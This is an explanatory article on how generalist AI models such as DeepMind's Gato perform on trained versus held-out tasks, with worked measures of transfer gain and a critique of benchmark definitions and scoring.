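# Generalist AI models on tasks they were trained for and tasks they were not

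## What separates a trained task from an unseen one

A generalist AI model is a single neural network that performs many different tasks. DeepMind's Gato plays video games, captions images and moves a robot arm with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers build such models partly in the hope that training on many tasks will help with new ones. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a generalist agent as one that performs diverse tasks and also adapts its behaviour to new situations.

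A model can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. Suppose two networks, A and B, each control a robot arm, were trained on the same 100 tasks, and succeed 90% of the time on those tasks. Network A has in effect stored 100 separate routines and selects one by recognising which instruction it was given. Network B has learned what the tasks have in common, such as how to find the object named in an instruction and how to close a gripper round it. The networks have the same average score on the 100 tasks, but testing them on a 101st might reveal the difference.

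Training does not automatically favour B. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes how the failure arises in meta-learning, where a network trains on many tasks to learn new ones from a few examples. If a single function can solve every training task without using the examples, the network can memorise that function and ignore the examples. It then fails to adapt to a new task from its examples. Designers usually avoid this by choosing training tasks that no single function can solve. Ordinary multi-task training does not include this precaution. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues trained networks on a simulated benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks. In the multi-task experiments, each network received a code with one slot for each training task, so there was no slot for a task outside the set.

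### How these models learn

Most large generalist models are transformers, networks that process sequences of tokens. A token is a small unit of data, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a rounded-off joint angle. At each position in the sequence, the transformer weighs the other positions available to it by relevance, then makes a prediction. Any data that can be converted into tokens can go into the same sequence, so one transformer can handle text, play games and control robots.

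In reinforcement learning, a network acts by trial and error, and training strengthens the choices that led to more reward. Behaviour cloning instead trains the network, without reward, to predict the actions taken in recorded demonstrations. In Zhu's notation, the network is a policy π(a | h, g), which gives the probability of each action a, given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. Behaviour cloning adjusts the weights θ to maximise the sum of log π(a | h, g) over all the demonstrated actions. This objective does not favour doing better than the demonstrator. Small errors can also lead the network into situations that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes more errors.

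Distillation means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of one or more others. Behaviour cloning is a form of distillation when the demonstrators are neural networks. These are often specialists, which are models trained on one task or one narrow family of tasks.

### Tasks and instances

A task consists of an environment or kind of input, a goal, and a way of scoring. Its instances differ only in details such as starting position. For example, putting a carrot on a plate is a task, and each place the carrot might start is a different instance. A trained task is one the model saw examples of during training. A held-out task is one whose data the developers kept out of training so they could test the model on it. An unseen task is any task absent from training, whether the developers held it out or someone invented it later.

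Researchers use the word "task" loosely. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "tasks", "levels" and "environment instances" more or less interchangeably. The original *Meta-World* (2019) defines a task as a reward function, an initial object position and a target position, so moving a puck to a different starting position makes a new task. It also distinguishes parametric variation, which a few numbers can describe, such as the position of the puck, from non-parametric variation, which is a difference in kind, such as that between reaching for a puck and opening a window. This distinction is more useful and comes close to the one between instance and task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) gives the example of a simulated running robot, for which a new target speed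 is parametric variation, while running to a given place belongs to another family of tasks.

The number of unseen tasks in an evaluation depends heavily on what counts as a separate task. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) describes two modes of the Meta-World benchmark. In ML1, the training tasks are 50 object and goal positions for one manipulation, and the test uses 50 other positions. In ML45, the training tasks are 45 kinds of manipulation, and the test uses five others. A report of success on 50 unseen tasks may therefore mean that a robot arm performed one familiar manipulation with 50 new object and goal positions. The two modes also differ in difficulty. McLean and colleagues got only modest results from two standard adaptation methods on held-out kinds of manipulation, and they observe that current methods struggle less when only positions change.

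For a long time, much reinforcement learning research did not test networks even on new instances of the task they were trained for. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers using the common Atari games evaluated a network on exactly the environment it had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used separate training and test levels of a platform game, CoinRun, and found that networks overfit even to surprisingly large sets of training levels. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concluded that picking an algorithm by its training performance leads to the wrong choice if the aim is generalisation.

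### Kinds of novelty

"Unseen" covers a wide range. Suppose that a robot has trained on putting a carrot on a plate. In rough order of distance from that task, it might then meet:

1. a new instance: the carrot lies somewhere else on the same table;
2. a new object or scene: a courgette replaces the carrot, or the table stands in another kitchen;
3. a new goal: the carrot must go into the sink, or the robot must rotate a bottle that it has only ever picked up;
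4. new rules: the same actions have different effects, as with an arm of another build or a game with unfamiliar physics;
5. a new domain: the input is now a board game or a page of algebra.

A task is new if it has a new goal, new rules or a new domain. Whether new objects or scenes also make a task new is disputed. A courgette that the gripper can hold like a carrot is hardly more than a new instance of the same task, while a wet plate that needs a different grip begins to look like a new task. Test results are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the object and how the robot's movements had to change.

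Other schemes divide the range differently. *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* (2024) sorts Meta-World tasks into three tiers: the training tasks with different positions, similar tasks with a small difference in kind (such as a wall in the way), and entirely different manipulations. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalisation. The finest division for robots is in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025). They define a task by its possible starting states, its instruction and its test for success, then classify changes by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or which movements an expert would make. Combining these gives 22 separate axes of novelty.

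The order above is by distance from training, which is only a loose guide to difficulty. In 885 trials with open robot models, Gao and colleagues found that changes in appearance alone generally hurt performance less than changes that required new movements, as one would expect. Moving the camera was an exception, even though it changes neither the objects nor the goal. The models also mostly did poorly when an instruction described the same movement in different words.

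### Three kinds of help

How much a model may learn about a new task before it is scored matters as much as how new the task is. Writing the model as a policy π(a | h, g) with weights θ makes it easy to distinguish the options for how much learning to allow.

In a zero-shot attempt, the model is given no examples of the task and its weights stay fixed. It has only the instruction and its observations. Kirk and colleagues rule out training on the test environments or having data from them in advance, but they allow a network with memory to adjust during a single attempt.

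In-context adaptation also leaves θ unchanged, but h grows, and the model improves at the task from examples or experience in its input or memory. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks this way by conditioning on their own past actions and observations. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the sign to look for, a score that rises as the history lengthens while the weights stay frozen. A score that starts high and stays flat points to a good zero-shot policy instead. The cause of the rise is less settled, but the leading hypothesis is that the network carries out some learning procedure of its own while it processes the input.

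Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ, by training it further on a small amount of data from the new task. With enough data, almost any network can learn almost any task that specialist models can learn, so success after fine-tuning means little unless we know how much data it took.

That amount, k, needs a unit, because it may count either demonstrations, each of which contains a solution, or episodes in which the model has to find a solution itself. In McLean and colleagues' tests, k was 10 episodes of practice on each new task, which gave the model much less help than 10 demonstrations would have.

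### Three measures

The usual headline figure is the mean score on N trained tasks:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where each s is the score on one task, such as the percentage of attempts that succeed. A mean of 90% may come from 90% on every task or from perfection on nine tenths of them and total failure on the rest. It can also swing with choices that have nothing to do with the breadth of the model. McLean and colleagues trained one multi-task method, PaCo, on ten Meta-World tasks with two versions of the reward. It succeeded 26.2% of the time with one version and 73.6% with the other, on the same ten tasks.

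For new tasks the corresponding figure is S(k), the mean score after k examples, and S(0) is the zero-shot score. Neither figure isolates what the earlier training contributed. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the core idea of transfer as experience on one task improving learning on a related but different one. To measure it one needs a from-scratch baseline, the same network given only the new task's data, with no earlier training. The transfer gain is the difference:

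G(k) = S_pretrained(k) − S_scratch(k)

An invented example shows the effect of the subtraction. Networks A and B from the opening both average 90% on their 100 trained tasks. On a new task, both networks and the baseline receive 0, 10 or 100 demonstrations. Scores are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

| Demonstrations (k) | From scratch | A | B | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
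| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 75 | 0 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

A and the baseline both reach 70% after 100 demonstrations, so the 100 earlier tasks contributed nothing to A's score. Without the baseline, that score would look like respectable adaptation. B's gain over the baseline falls from 55 points with 10 demonstrations to 20 with 100, even though B keeps improving, because the baseline improves faster. A gain reported without k, the number of demonstrations, is therefore close to useless. B also does better with 10 demonstrations (75%) than the baseline does with 100 (70%), which may matter more to anyone who has to collect demonstrations by hand.

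Transfer can also be negative. A third network that scored 10% after 10 demonstrations would have a gain of −10 points, meaning it would have done better at the new task without its earlier training.

The formula has limitations. On tasks where guessing sometimes succeeds, the baseline starts above zero, near 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test. A very large network trained only on ten demonstrations may also be a weak baseline that a small specialist might easily beat, so a large G(k) does not prove that pretraining was the best use of the effort. The baseline also doesn't account for the earlier training, which may have taken far more resources than the new task is worth.

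Many researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is the score on training instances minus the score on test instances. Applying it to whole tasks gives zero-shot gaps of 90 points for A and 50 for B, which ranks them correctly. But Kirk and colleagues warn that a network acting at random on both training and test instances has a gap of zero, the best value a sensible network could achieve. They recommend using the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

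### A new racetrack: task or instance?

Drone racing doesn't fit these definitions neatly. A small quadrotor has to pass through a series of gates in order, as fast as it can, and a single crash often destroys it. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes each track as a separate engineering problem in practice, which takes competition teams days to weeks. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to replace this track-by-track work with one network. They trained it by reinforcement learning in 96 simulated environments at once, and whenever the reward on a track stopped changing, the system was likely to replace that track with a newly generated one. One version of the network received the drone's motion and the relative positions of the next two gates. Another used a small camera image, in which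 the next gate appeared brightest, and some data on the drone's motion.

The zero-shot test used 40 tracks absent from training, with no practice laps and no change to the weights. The generalist succeeded in 69.8% of cases when given position data and 60.8% when given images. Environment as Policy, an earlier method for unseen tracks, succeeded in 2.4%, and specialists each trained on a single track succeeded in 0.0%. On four well-known layouts, the generalist's laps were 14.52% slower than those of specialists flying the tracks they had trained on. The generalist also completed all four layouts with a real drone.

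Green and colleagues report that the generalist improves on Environment as Policy by a factor of 7.4. That factor is the ratio of two scores that combine success with lap time, 0.1652 for the generalist and 0.0222 for the earlier method. The earlier method's score seems too high for its 2.4% success rate, which would give about 0.005 even at its fastest reported average lap of 4.7 seconds. The score and the success rate may come from different settings or count successes differently. The generalist is far ahead either way, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

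The specialists' failures are more instructive than the ratio. Green and colleagues placed one extra gate on the figure of eight that a specialist already flew. The drone cleared the gate, then lost stability and crashed. A specialist trained on another track turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unfamiliar one, because its own track had required that turn. Each specialist had apparently learned one sequence of observations and actions, much as network A stored its routines.

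Green and colleagues call a new track a new task, and there are arguments for this. A different layout demands different movements, which Gao and colleagues would count as a change in behaviour and not merely in appearance, and specialists that excelled on the tracks they were trained on failed completely on new ones. But the goal, the scoring, the physics of the drone and the kind of input all stay the same. Two tracks differ only in the positions and orientations of their gates, which makes the difference parametric variation. The test tracks were also closely related to the training tracks. The generator that supplied the training tracks also produced 31 of the 40 test tracks, and human designers drew the other nine. Green and colleagues themselves describe their evaluation as one within a fixed distribution.

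An unseen track seems better classed as a new instance of a task than as a new task. The specialists failed completely, but difficulty cannot decide the classification. If it did, the same track would be a new task for the specialist and a new instance for the generalist, and nobody could say what a test contained without first knowing who had passed it. A more natural reading is that the specialists had learned only one instance of racing through gates, not the task itself. The generalist did learn the task, which is a real achievement, but its 69.8% score was on unseen instances and doesn't show how it would perform on unseen tasks.

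Two other racing studies from 2026 support this reading, since the results in both depend a good deal on what varied in training. The network in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) trained on a fixed layout with shifting obstacles. It copes with randomly placed obstacles and with gates slightly out of position, but it fails on unseen layouts. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), which concerns races against an opponent, one network trained on four dissimilar tracks beat a conventional planning controller on unseen tracks, though it did slightly worse than networks trained for those tracks.

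Green and colleagues also measured transfer, but by training time instead of score. They fine-tuned the generalist on one track at a time and compared it with a specialist trained from scratch. On average, the generalist needed 23.19% of the specialist's training iterations and ended with lower lap times. The comparison leaves out the 500 million simulated time steps used to train the generalist, so the method reduces total training only for a team that has many tracks to fly. They say they have yet to examine moving gates, unfamiliar kinds of obstacle and tracks from outside the training family, all of which would bring the test closer to a new task.

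## Gato: its scores on trained tasks and on held-out tasks

Unlike the drone racers of the last section, which learned one task on many tracks, Gato learned hundreds of tasks. DeepMind presented it in May 2022, and its developers tested it on only a few tasks it had not been trained on. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a transformer with 1.18 billion weights that plays Atari games, captions images, holds simple conversations and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still called Gato the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision-making tasks.

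Reed and colleagues hypothesized that one network could become capable at a large number of tasks, and that it could then adapt to even more with little extra data. Their evidence on adaptation, which consists of four held-out tasks in simulation and some tests of block stacking, is much thinner than their evidence on trained tasks.

### Turning everything into one sequence

Each kind of data needs its own rule for conversion into tokens:

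- Text: a standard program splits it into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, and each piece becomes an integer from 0 to 31,999.
- Images: the system cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and reads them row by row. A small image network turns each square into a list of numbers that the transformer can use directly.
- Button presses and other discrete values: these become integers from 0 to 1,023.
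- Joint angles, joint torques and other continuous values: the system squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1, sorts them into 1,024 bins of equal width, and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023.

The squeezing step uses a logarithm:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

where sgn(x) is the sign of x. A joint angle of 2 radians gives 0.52, which falls in bin 779 and becomes token 32,779. The logarithm gives small values finer resolution. Of the 512 bins for positive numbers, about 233 cover the values from 0 to 1, and the rest have to cover everything from 1 to 256. Actions skip this step because they already lie between −1 and 1.

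Button presses and word pieces share the same integers, so the network has to infer from context which of the two an integer stands for. The order of the tokens helps, because each timestep contains the observation, a separator and then the action, and timesteps appear in chronological order. A timestep therefore uses one token for each word piece, image square, observed number and action value, plus one for the separator. The number of tokens per timestep greatly affects what Gato can learn from a prompt.

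### A loss that counts only text and actions

Gato trains by predicting the next token, as a language model does, but only some of its predictions count. For a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

summed over every position l and every sequence in the batch. The mask m(l) is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Image squares and sensor readings thus inform the predictions without being targets themselves.

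On control data, this is the behaviour-cloning objective from the previous section, with the earlier tokens as the history h. Gato received no reward in training and never practised a task. It was also not directly trained to predict the effects of its actions. Such training might have helped. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) reports that a later model of the same general kind performed significantly better at sequential decisions when it also learned to predict observations.

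Reed and colleagues trained the whole network on this mixture for a million steps, which took about four days. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens. Some later designs start with a model that already handles language and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) adapts one to games, robot control and user interfaces.

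### A demonstration as the name of the task

The observations do not always reveal the task. In Meta-World, the same simulated arm, with the same sensors and kind of action, may have to open a window or push a puck. Reed and colleagues used prompts to specify the task, whereas McLean and colleagues used a code with one slot per training task. In training, a quarter of Reed and colleagues' sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task, recorded from the same demonstrator. Half of these extracts came from the end of the episode and often showed the goal achieved. The other half came from random points in the episode.

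At test time Gato works in a loop:

1. The system converts a successful demonstration of the task into tokens and places the first 1,024 of them at the start of the sequence.
2. The environment supplies an observation, which the system adds as further tokens.
3. Gato samples the action one token at a time.
4. The system converts those tokens back into a button press or a set of joint commands and carries out the action, which leads to a new observation.

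Reed and colleagues prompted Gato this way by default in their control tests. On a trained task, the demonstration mainly identifies the task, because it contains little that Gato has not already seen in training. A prompt could in principle also describe a task outside the training set, which a code with fixed slots cannot do. But training did not require Gato to learn a new task from a prompt. Every training prompt came from a task it was being trained on, so it could always succeed by recognising the task and doing what it had learned for it.

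Some evidence suggests that Gato recognises tasks. Reed and colleagues took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks and averaged the network's internal activity halfway through its layers. When they plotted the results in two dimensions, episodes of the same task formed clear clusters, and related tasks were close together. Cartpole swing-up, a task they had held out of training, appeared next to another task from the same family. The network apparently represents an unfamiliar task as similar to related ones, though that alone doesn't mean it can perform the task.

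### Where the demonstrations came from

Gato's training data covered 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text or of images with text, which add up to the often-quoted total of 604 tasks. Control data made up 85.3% of the training sequences.

Most of the demonstrators were specialist reinforcement-learning networks. For each Atari game, for example, DeepMind trained a specialist for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes during training. Many of those episodes would have been poor because the specialist was still learning, so Reed and colleagues trained Gato on episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert return. They defined the expert return as the specialist's best average over a long run of episodes.

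Two families of tasks used other kinds of demonstrator. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, the demonstrations came from a scripted program that used information a player would not have. In DM Lab, a set of 3D worlds seen in the first person, they all came from a single network. DeepMind had trained it on 18 levels, then ran it on those and 237 others "without further training", according to an early version of the paper quoted in *A generalist agent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Gato's "expert" had therefore not trained on most of the DM Lab levels, so Gato could match it on those levels without playing them well.

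The count of 596 also depends on a loose definition of a separate task. Gato trained on 254 DM Lab levels, 43% of the total. The handmade levels test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using a tool, but each keeps almost the same map between episodes and varies mainly in wall colours or lighting. The DM Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance or move, accounts for 110 tasks because it appears in four versions: with numerical observations, with images, and with two degrees of random change to the size, density and joints of the bodies. Another 38 tasks come from removing different combinations of limbs from three simulated walkers and hoppers. Randomly changing a body's density is parametric variation as defined in the previous section, so under a stricter definition many of these entries would count as instances rather than separate tasks.

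Gato trained on some of this data more often than on the rest. Standard Atari games supplied 9.5% of the training sequences but only 1.26 billion tokens of recorded play, so Gato must have gone through that play about 40 times. The control suite with large random changes supplied 791 billion tokens, and Gato trained on about 2% of them. Good Atari scores would therefore be little evidence of how Gato handles variety. The control suite is closer to a test of how it handles situations that do not exactly match its training data.

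### Scores on the trained tasks

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is the performance of a network acting at random and 100 is the expert's, averaging 50 attempts at each task. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. The researchers give this as 450 out of 604, but that total includes the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert to compare with. The 450 tasks are about 76% of the control tasks.

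The averages by family are more informative:

| Family | Trained tasks | Mean score (expert = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in grid worlds) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DM Lab (first-person 3D worlds) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Manipulation Playground (another simulated arm) | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 |
| DM Control Suite, numerical observations | 30 | 63.6 |
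| Modular RL (walkers and hoppers with missing limbs) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (randomly generated video games) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Block stacking in simulation | 1 | 58.0 |
| Atari, extended set | 28 | 57.8 |
| Atari, standard set | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, images | 28 | 26.3 |

The mean score is 65.3 if every family counts equally and 75.8 if every task counts equally. The second figure is higher because nearly half of the tasks in the table are from DM Lab.

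Gato also scores much higher on the version of the control suite that gives it positions and speeds as numbers (63.6 on average) than on the version that gives it images (26.3). The sets of tasks and the demonstrators were not identical, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a good part of Gato's difficulty was in interpreting images.

Gato played Atari better than its mean score of 30.9 suggests. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 games and more than doubled it on 11. The mean is low because it compares Gato with specialists, which far exceed human players on many games. On BabyAI's hardest level, Gato scored 75% after training on 100,000 demonstrations of that level and on many other tasks. Two earlier networks, each trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%.

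Training on many kinds of tasks may also have lowered Gato's scores on individual ones. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on the 51 standard Atari games alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. On the other seven games, the demonstrators were also below human level. A smaller network with 79 million weights, trained only on Meta-World, succeeded 96.6% of the time across that benchmark's 50 tasks.

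The Atari gap may exist because the other tasks interfered with Atari in Gato's weights, or because Gato had less practice at Atari. The two Atari sets together made up under a fifth of its training sequences. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reed and colleagues attribute the gap to limited capacity and expect a larger model to close some of it. They kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Even at 1.18 billion weights, it took slightly longer than the 0.05 seconds available for each action.

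"A Generalist Agent" compares versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, trained on the same data. After the same number of tokens, the larger networks scored clearly higher, but the test covered only trained tasks. A larger network may score higher on those because it stores more routines, like network A in the previous section, so the higher scores are not evidence of better performance on new tasks.

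### Four held-out tasks

To find out whether Gato could learn a completely new task efficiently, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks before training:

- cartpole swing-up, from the DM Control Suite: move a cart so that the pole hinged to it swings upright;
- assembly, from Meta-World: fit one part onto another with the simulated arm;
- a foraging task from DM Lab: collect the green apples, then the gold one;
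- Boxing, from Atari.

Assembly, foraging and boxing each come from a family that supplied dozens of trained tasks. Assembly and foraging set new goals, but the arm in one and the kind of 3D world in the other are familiar from training. Boxing differs more from the trained tasks in its family because it has its own rules and graphics, and shares little with the other Atari games except the console.

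*A Generalist Agent* compares four networks on each new task. One was trained on all the remaining data. Another was trained only on the family that the new task came from, which for assembly meant the other Meta-World tasks. A third was trained on text and images but no control tasks. The last was the from-scratch baseline. All four had 364 million weights, because training every variant at Gato's full size would have taken too much computing power.

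Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on 1, 3, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. They drew these at random from a specialist's best 2,000 episodes and repeated the draw three times. Fine-tuning lasted 10,000 steps regardless of the number of demonstrations.

The comparison with the from-scratch baseline gives the transfer gain G(k) from the previous section. The network trained only on one family makes another subtraction possible:

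B(k) = S_all(k) − S_family(k)

B(k) is the gain from breadth, meaning what the unrelated data added beyond closely related practice. If training on many kinds of task teaches something general, B(k) should be positive. Reed and colleagues show the scores as curves and describe the pattern in words:

| Held-out task | All data | Same family only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | best | second best | no better than scratch |
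| Assembly | best, by a smaller margin | second best | worse than scratch |
| Apple foraging | near the maximum score | near the maximum score | better than scratch |
| Boxing | worse than scratch | worse than scratch | worse than scratch |

Training on a wider range of data improved Gato's performance on cartpole swing-up. Text and images alone gave no benefit, so the extra gain probably came from control tasks in other families. This is the most encouraging of the four results, because block stacking and grid worlds are not obviously useful for learning to swing up a pole.

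On assembly the order was the same, and the margin between all data and Meta-World alone was smaller but held for every number of demonstrations. Training only on text and images made the network perform worse than no training, an example of negative transfer. Reed and colleagues point out that neither cartpole nor assembly involves images, so learning to process pictures and sentences was of little use.

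B(k) was near zero on the foraging task, but the test could hardly have detected a benefit from breadth. A network trained only on other DM Lab levels already came close to the maximum reward of 19, which left almost no room for the rest of the data to improve the score. Training on text and images did help compared with starting from scratch. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's simulated scenes look natural enough for skills learned from captioning photographs to carry over.

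On Boxing, the from-scratch network seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones, including the one trained on the other Atari games. Reed and colleagues guess that the game's images look too different from the rest of the data. That might explain why pretraining on text and images didn't help, but it is less convincing for a network trained on dozens of other Atari games, unless those games also look very different from one another. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that both Gato and the from-scratch version scored far below another model built for the task. Later work on transfer between Atari games, covered in a section below, uses more than one held-out game.

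Broader pretraining helped on two of the four tasks and did not help on Boxing. On the remaining task, any gain was undetectable because scores were already at the ceiling. *Gato's generalisation*, a critical essay on LessWrong, draws the main lesson that pretraining speeds up learning when it includes closely related tasks. The results fit that reading well, although cartpole and assembly also benefited somewhat from the rest of the data.

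Four tasks are a small sample for a network that trained on 596. Gato trained on 45 of Meta-World's 50 tasks, but assembly is the only Meta-World task in the held-out test. Reed and colleagues also pretrained each variant only once, so the three draws of demonstrations show how scores vary with the choice of demonstrations but not how they vary between pretraining runs. They report no significant differences between models on the parts of their benchmarks where they checked. The full-size Gato might have adapted better than these smaller versions did.

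### The best checkpoint

According to the appendix, each of these scores is the highest average over any five consecutive tests. Reed and colleagues tested the network every 100 steps during fine-tuning, with ten attempts each time.

This inflates the scores. Suppose a network's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout fine-tuning. An average of 50 attempts would typically differ from 50% by about seven points through chance alone, and the highest of nearly a hundred such averages would usually be above 60%. A network that learned the task, then overfitted and forgot it, would also be scored on its peak performance.

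The procedure also gives the network help beyond the demonstrations. Each fine-tuning run used 1,000 attempts at the task (100 tests of ten attempts) to find the best checkpoint. The network did not learn from those attempts, but someone with only one demonstration and no simulator would not know when to stop training.

All four networks had the same advantage, so their ranking is more reliable than their absolute scores. But the procedure inflates the scores of networks whose performance fluctuates more, so small differences are somewhat doubtful. The margin on assembly is more trustworthy than its size suggests because it appeared at every number of demonstrations.

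### Stacking unfamiliar shapes

Reed and colleagues also tested Gato on a benchmark in which a real robot arm has to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The blocks come in many shapes, some much harder to stack than others. For this test, Gato's training data excluded five sets of three blocks, so the objects were new, but the goal, arm, colours and scoring stayed the same.

Gato attempted each of the five sets 200 times, with no fine-tuning. It succeeded in 50.2% of attempts on average, from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest. A network trained by behaviour cloning on this task alone had averaged 49%. With 1,000 attempts, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.2 points, so the two performed about equally well. Learning hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato noticeably better or worse at stacking unfamiliar shapes.

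In a companion test, where the training data included the five sets, an earlier version of Gato scored 75.6% and the single-task network scored 74.6%. Gato therefore scored about 25 points lower on unfamiliar shapes, and the single-task network about 26 points lower. The comparison is rough because Gato's design changed between the tests, but if broad training had given Gato a general skill at handling objects, one would expect a bigger difference between the two drops in Gato's favor.

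After fine-tuning on ten demonstrations with the new shapes, Gato matched the agent that had supplied them. With 100 or 1,000 it did better than that agent, and with 5,000 its score fell slightly. In simulation, larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, although the version with 364 million weights overfitted with only one. The version with 79 million was clearly worse than both larger networks. This is the paper's only evidence that size improves adaptation as well as scores on trained tasks, and it concerns new shapes rather than a new goal.

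### Stacking blue on green

Reed and colleagues then had the arm stack the blue block on the green one, using the set of shapes on which Gato had done worst. In every stacking episode in Gato's training, the red block had gone onto the blue one, and the green one had been a distraction.

The researchers steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on them. Adding some simulated demonstrations of the new goal improved the result. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never produced a stable stack.

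In the notation of the previous section, G(500) is 59.5 points, a very large transfer gain and the paper's strongest result on a new goal. The baseline's failure shows that 500 demonstrations were far too few to learn stacking from scratch. Despite this gain, *RoboCat* (2023), which introduces a later robot model discussed below, describes Gato's manipulation abilities as limited.

Comparing Gato with this baseline, though, measures the value of pretraining, not breadth. Gato had already trained on 387,000 simulated and more than 15,000 real episodes of the same arm stacking the same kinds of block, while the from-scratch network had trained on none of them. A specialist trained only on red-on-blue stacking would also have known how to find a block, grip it and set it down without knocking over the one below. It might have adapted to the new colours as well as Gato, or better. Measuring the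 value of breadth would require fine-tuning such a specialist on the same 500 demonstrations, and Reed and colleagues do not report that comparison for this task.

### What breadth added to stacking

*A Generalist Agent* reports a comparison of this kind in an appendix, for the five sets of unfamiliar shapes, in simulation and with the 364-million-weight networks. The network pretrained only on stacking performed best overall. It matched a strong specialist baseline with one demonstration and beat it with more. The network pretrained on everything adapted less well, so B(k) was negative on the whole.

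Reed and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which Gato, at its current size, can give up general capacity to adapt effectively from few demonstrations. This reasonably describes what a user could do, but in saying it they also admit that the general capacity was not helping. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, a review of the field from the same year (2022), similarly concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework, while noting the hope that larger models would.

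In the appendix, Reed and colleagues report that a network pretrained only on control-suite data beat one pretrained on the full Gato mixture, both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it. They infer that Gato may not be using what it learned from text when it adapts to robotics. It is unclear which data "control suite" covers. If it means the DM Control Suite alone, the result without fine-tuning would be very odd, because a network that had never trained on stacking would have beaten one that had. The inference about text would make more sense if the network had trained on all the control tasks but not on the text and images.

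These results don't show what would have happened with blue on green. New shapes mostly require small adjustments to a movement that a stacking specialist has already learned, so a specialist should do well on them. A new goal also changes what the colours mean, and broader training could conceivably help more with that. But the paper separates the effect of broad training from that of stacking practice only in the appendix, where practice helped more.

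### Why a prompt was not enough

Reed and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach Gato new tasks. Gato takes a demonstration as its prompt, and they say it would have been ideal to teach it a new task that way, without changing its weights. But memory limits on their hardware kept the sequence too short to hold an informative demonstration.

The cost of a timestep shows how severe the limit was. The stacking robot has two cameras, each giving an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Cut into squares of 16 by 16, each image has 8 × 8 = 64 squares, so the two together cost 128 tokens before the arm's own sensors, the separator and the action. The totals for the real-robot data (980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 timesteps) imply about 156 tokens per timestep. Then

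1,024 / 156 ≈ 6.6

so six complete timesteps fit. At 20 timesteps a second, that is 0.3 seconds of a demonstration that lasts 20 seconds. A prompt of that length might show the arm beginning to move, or two blocks already stacked, but not how they came to be stacked.

The context limit is somewhat less restrictive for Atari. *Gato's generalisation* estimates that about 50 frames would fit, assuming each image takes 20 tokens. With one more token for the separator and one for the button press, each timestep takes 22 tokens, so 46 timesteps fit in 1,024 tokens. If each button press lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, as is common in Atari research, that is about three seconds of play. Someone who watched three seconds of Boxing would learn what the game looks like but little about how to win it.

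These figures are for a window containing only the demonstration, but Gato's own observations and actions also need space. At test time, Reed and colleagues added a form of memory that carries information over from earlier parts of the sequence. This improved performance, but Gato had not been trained with it.

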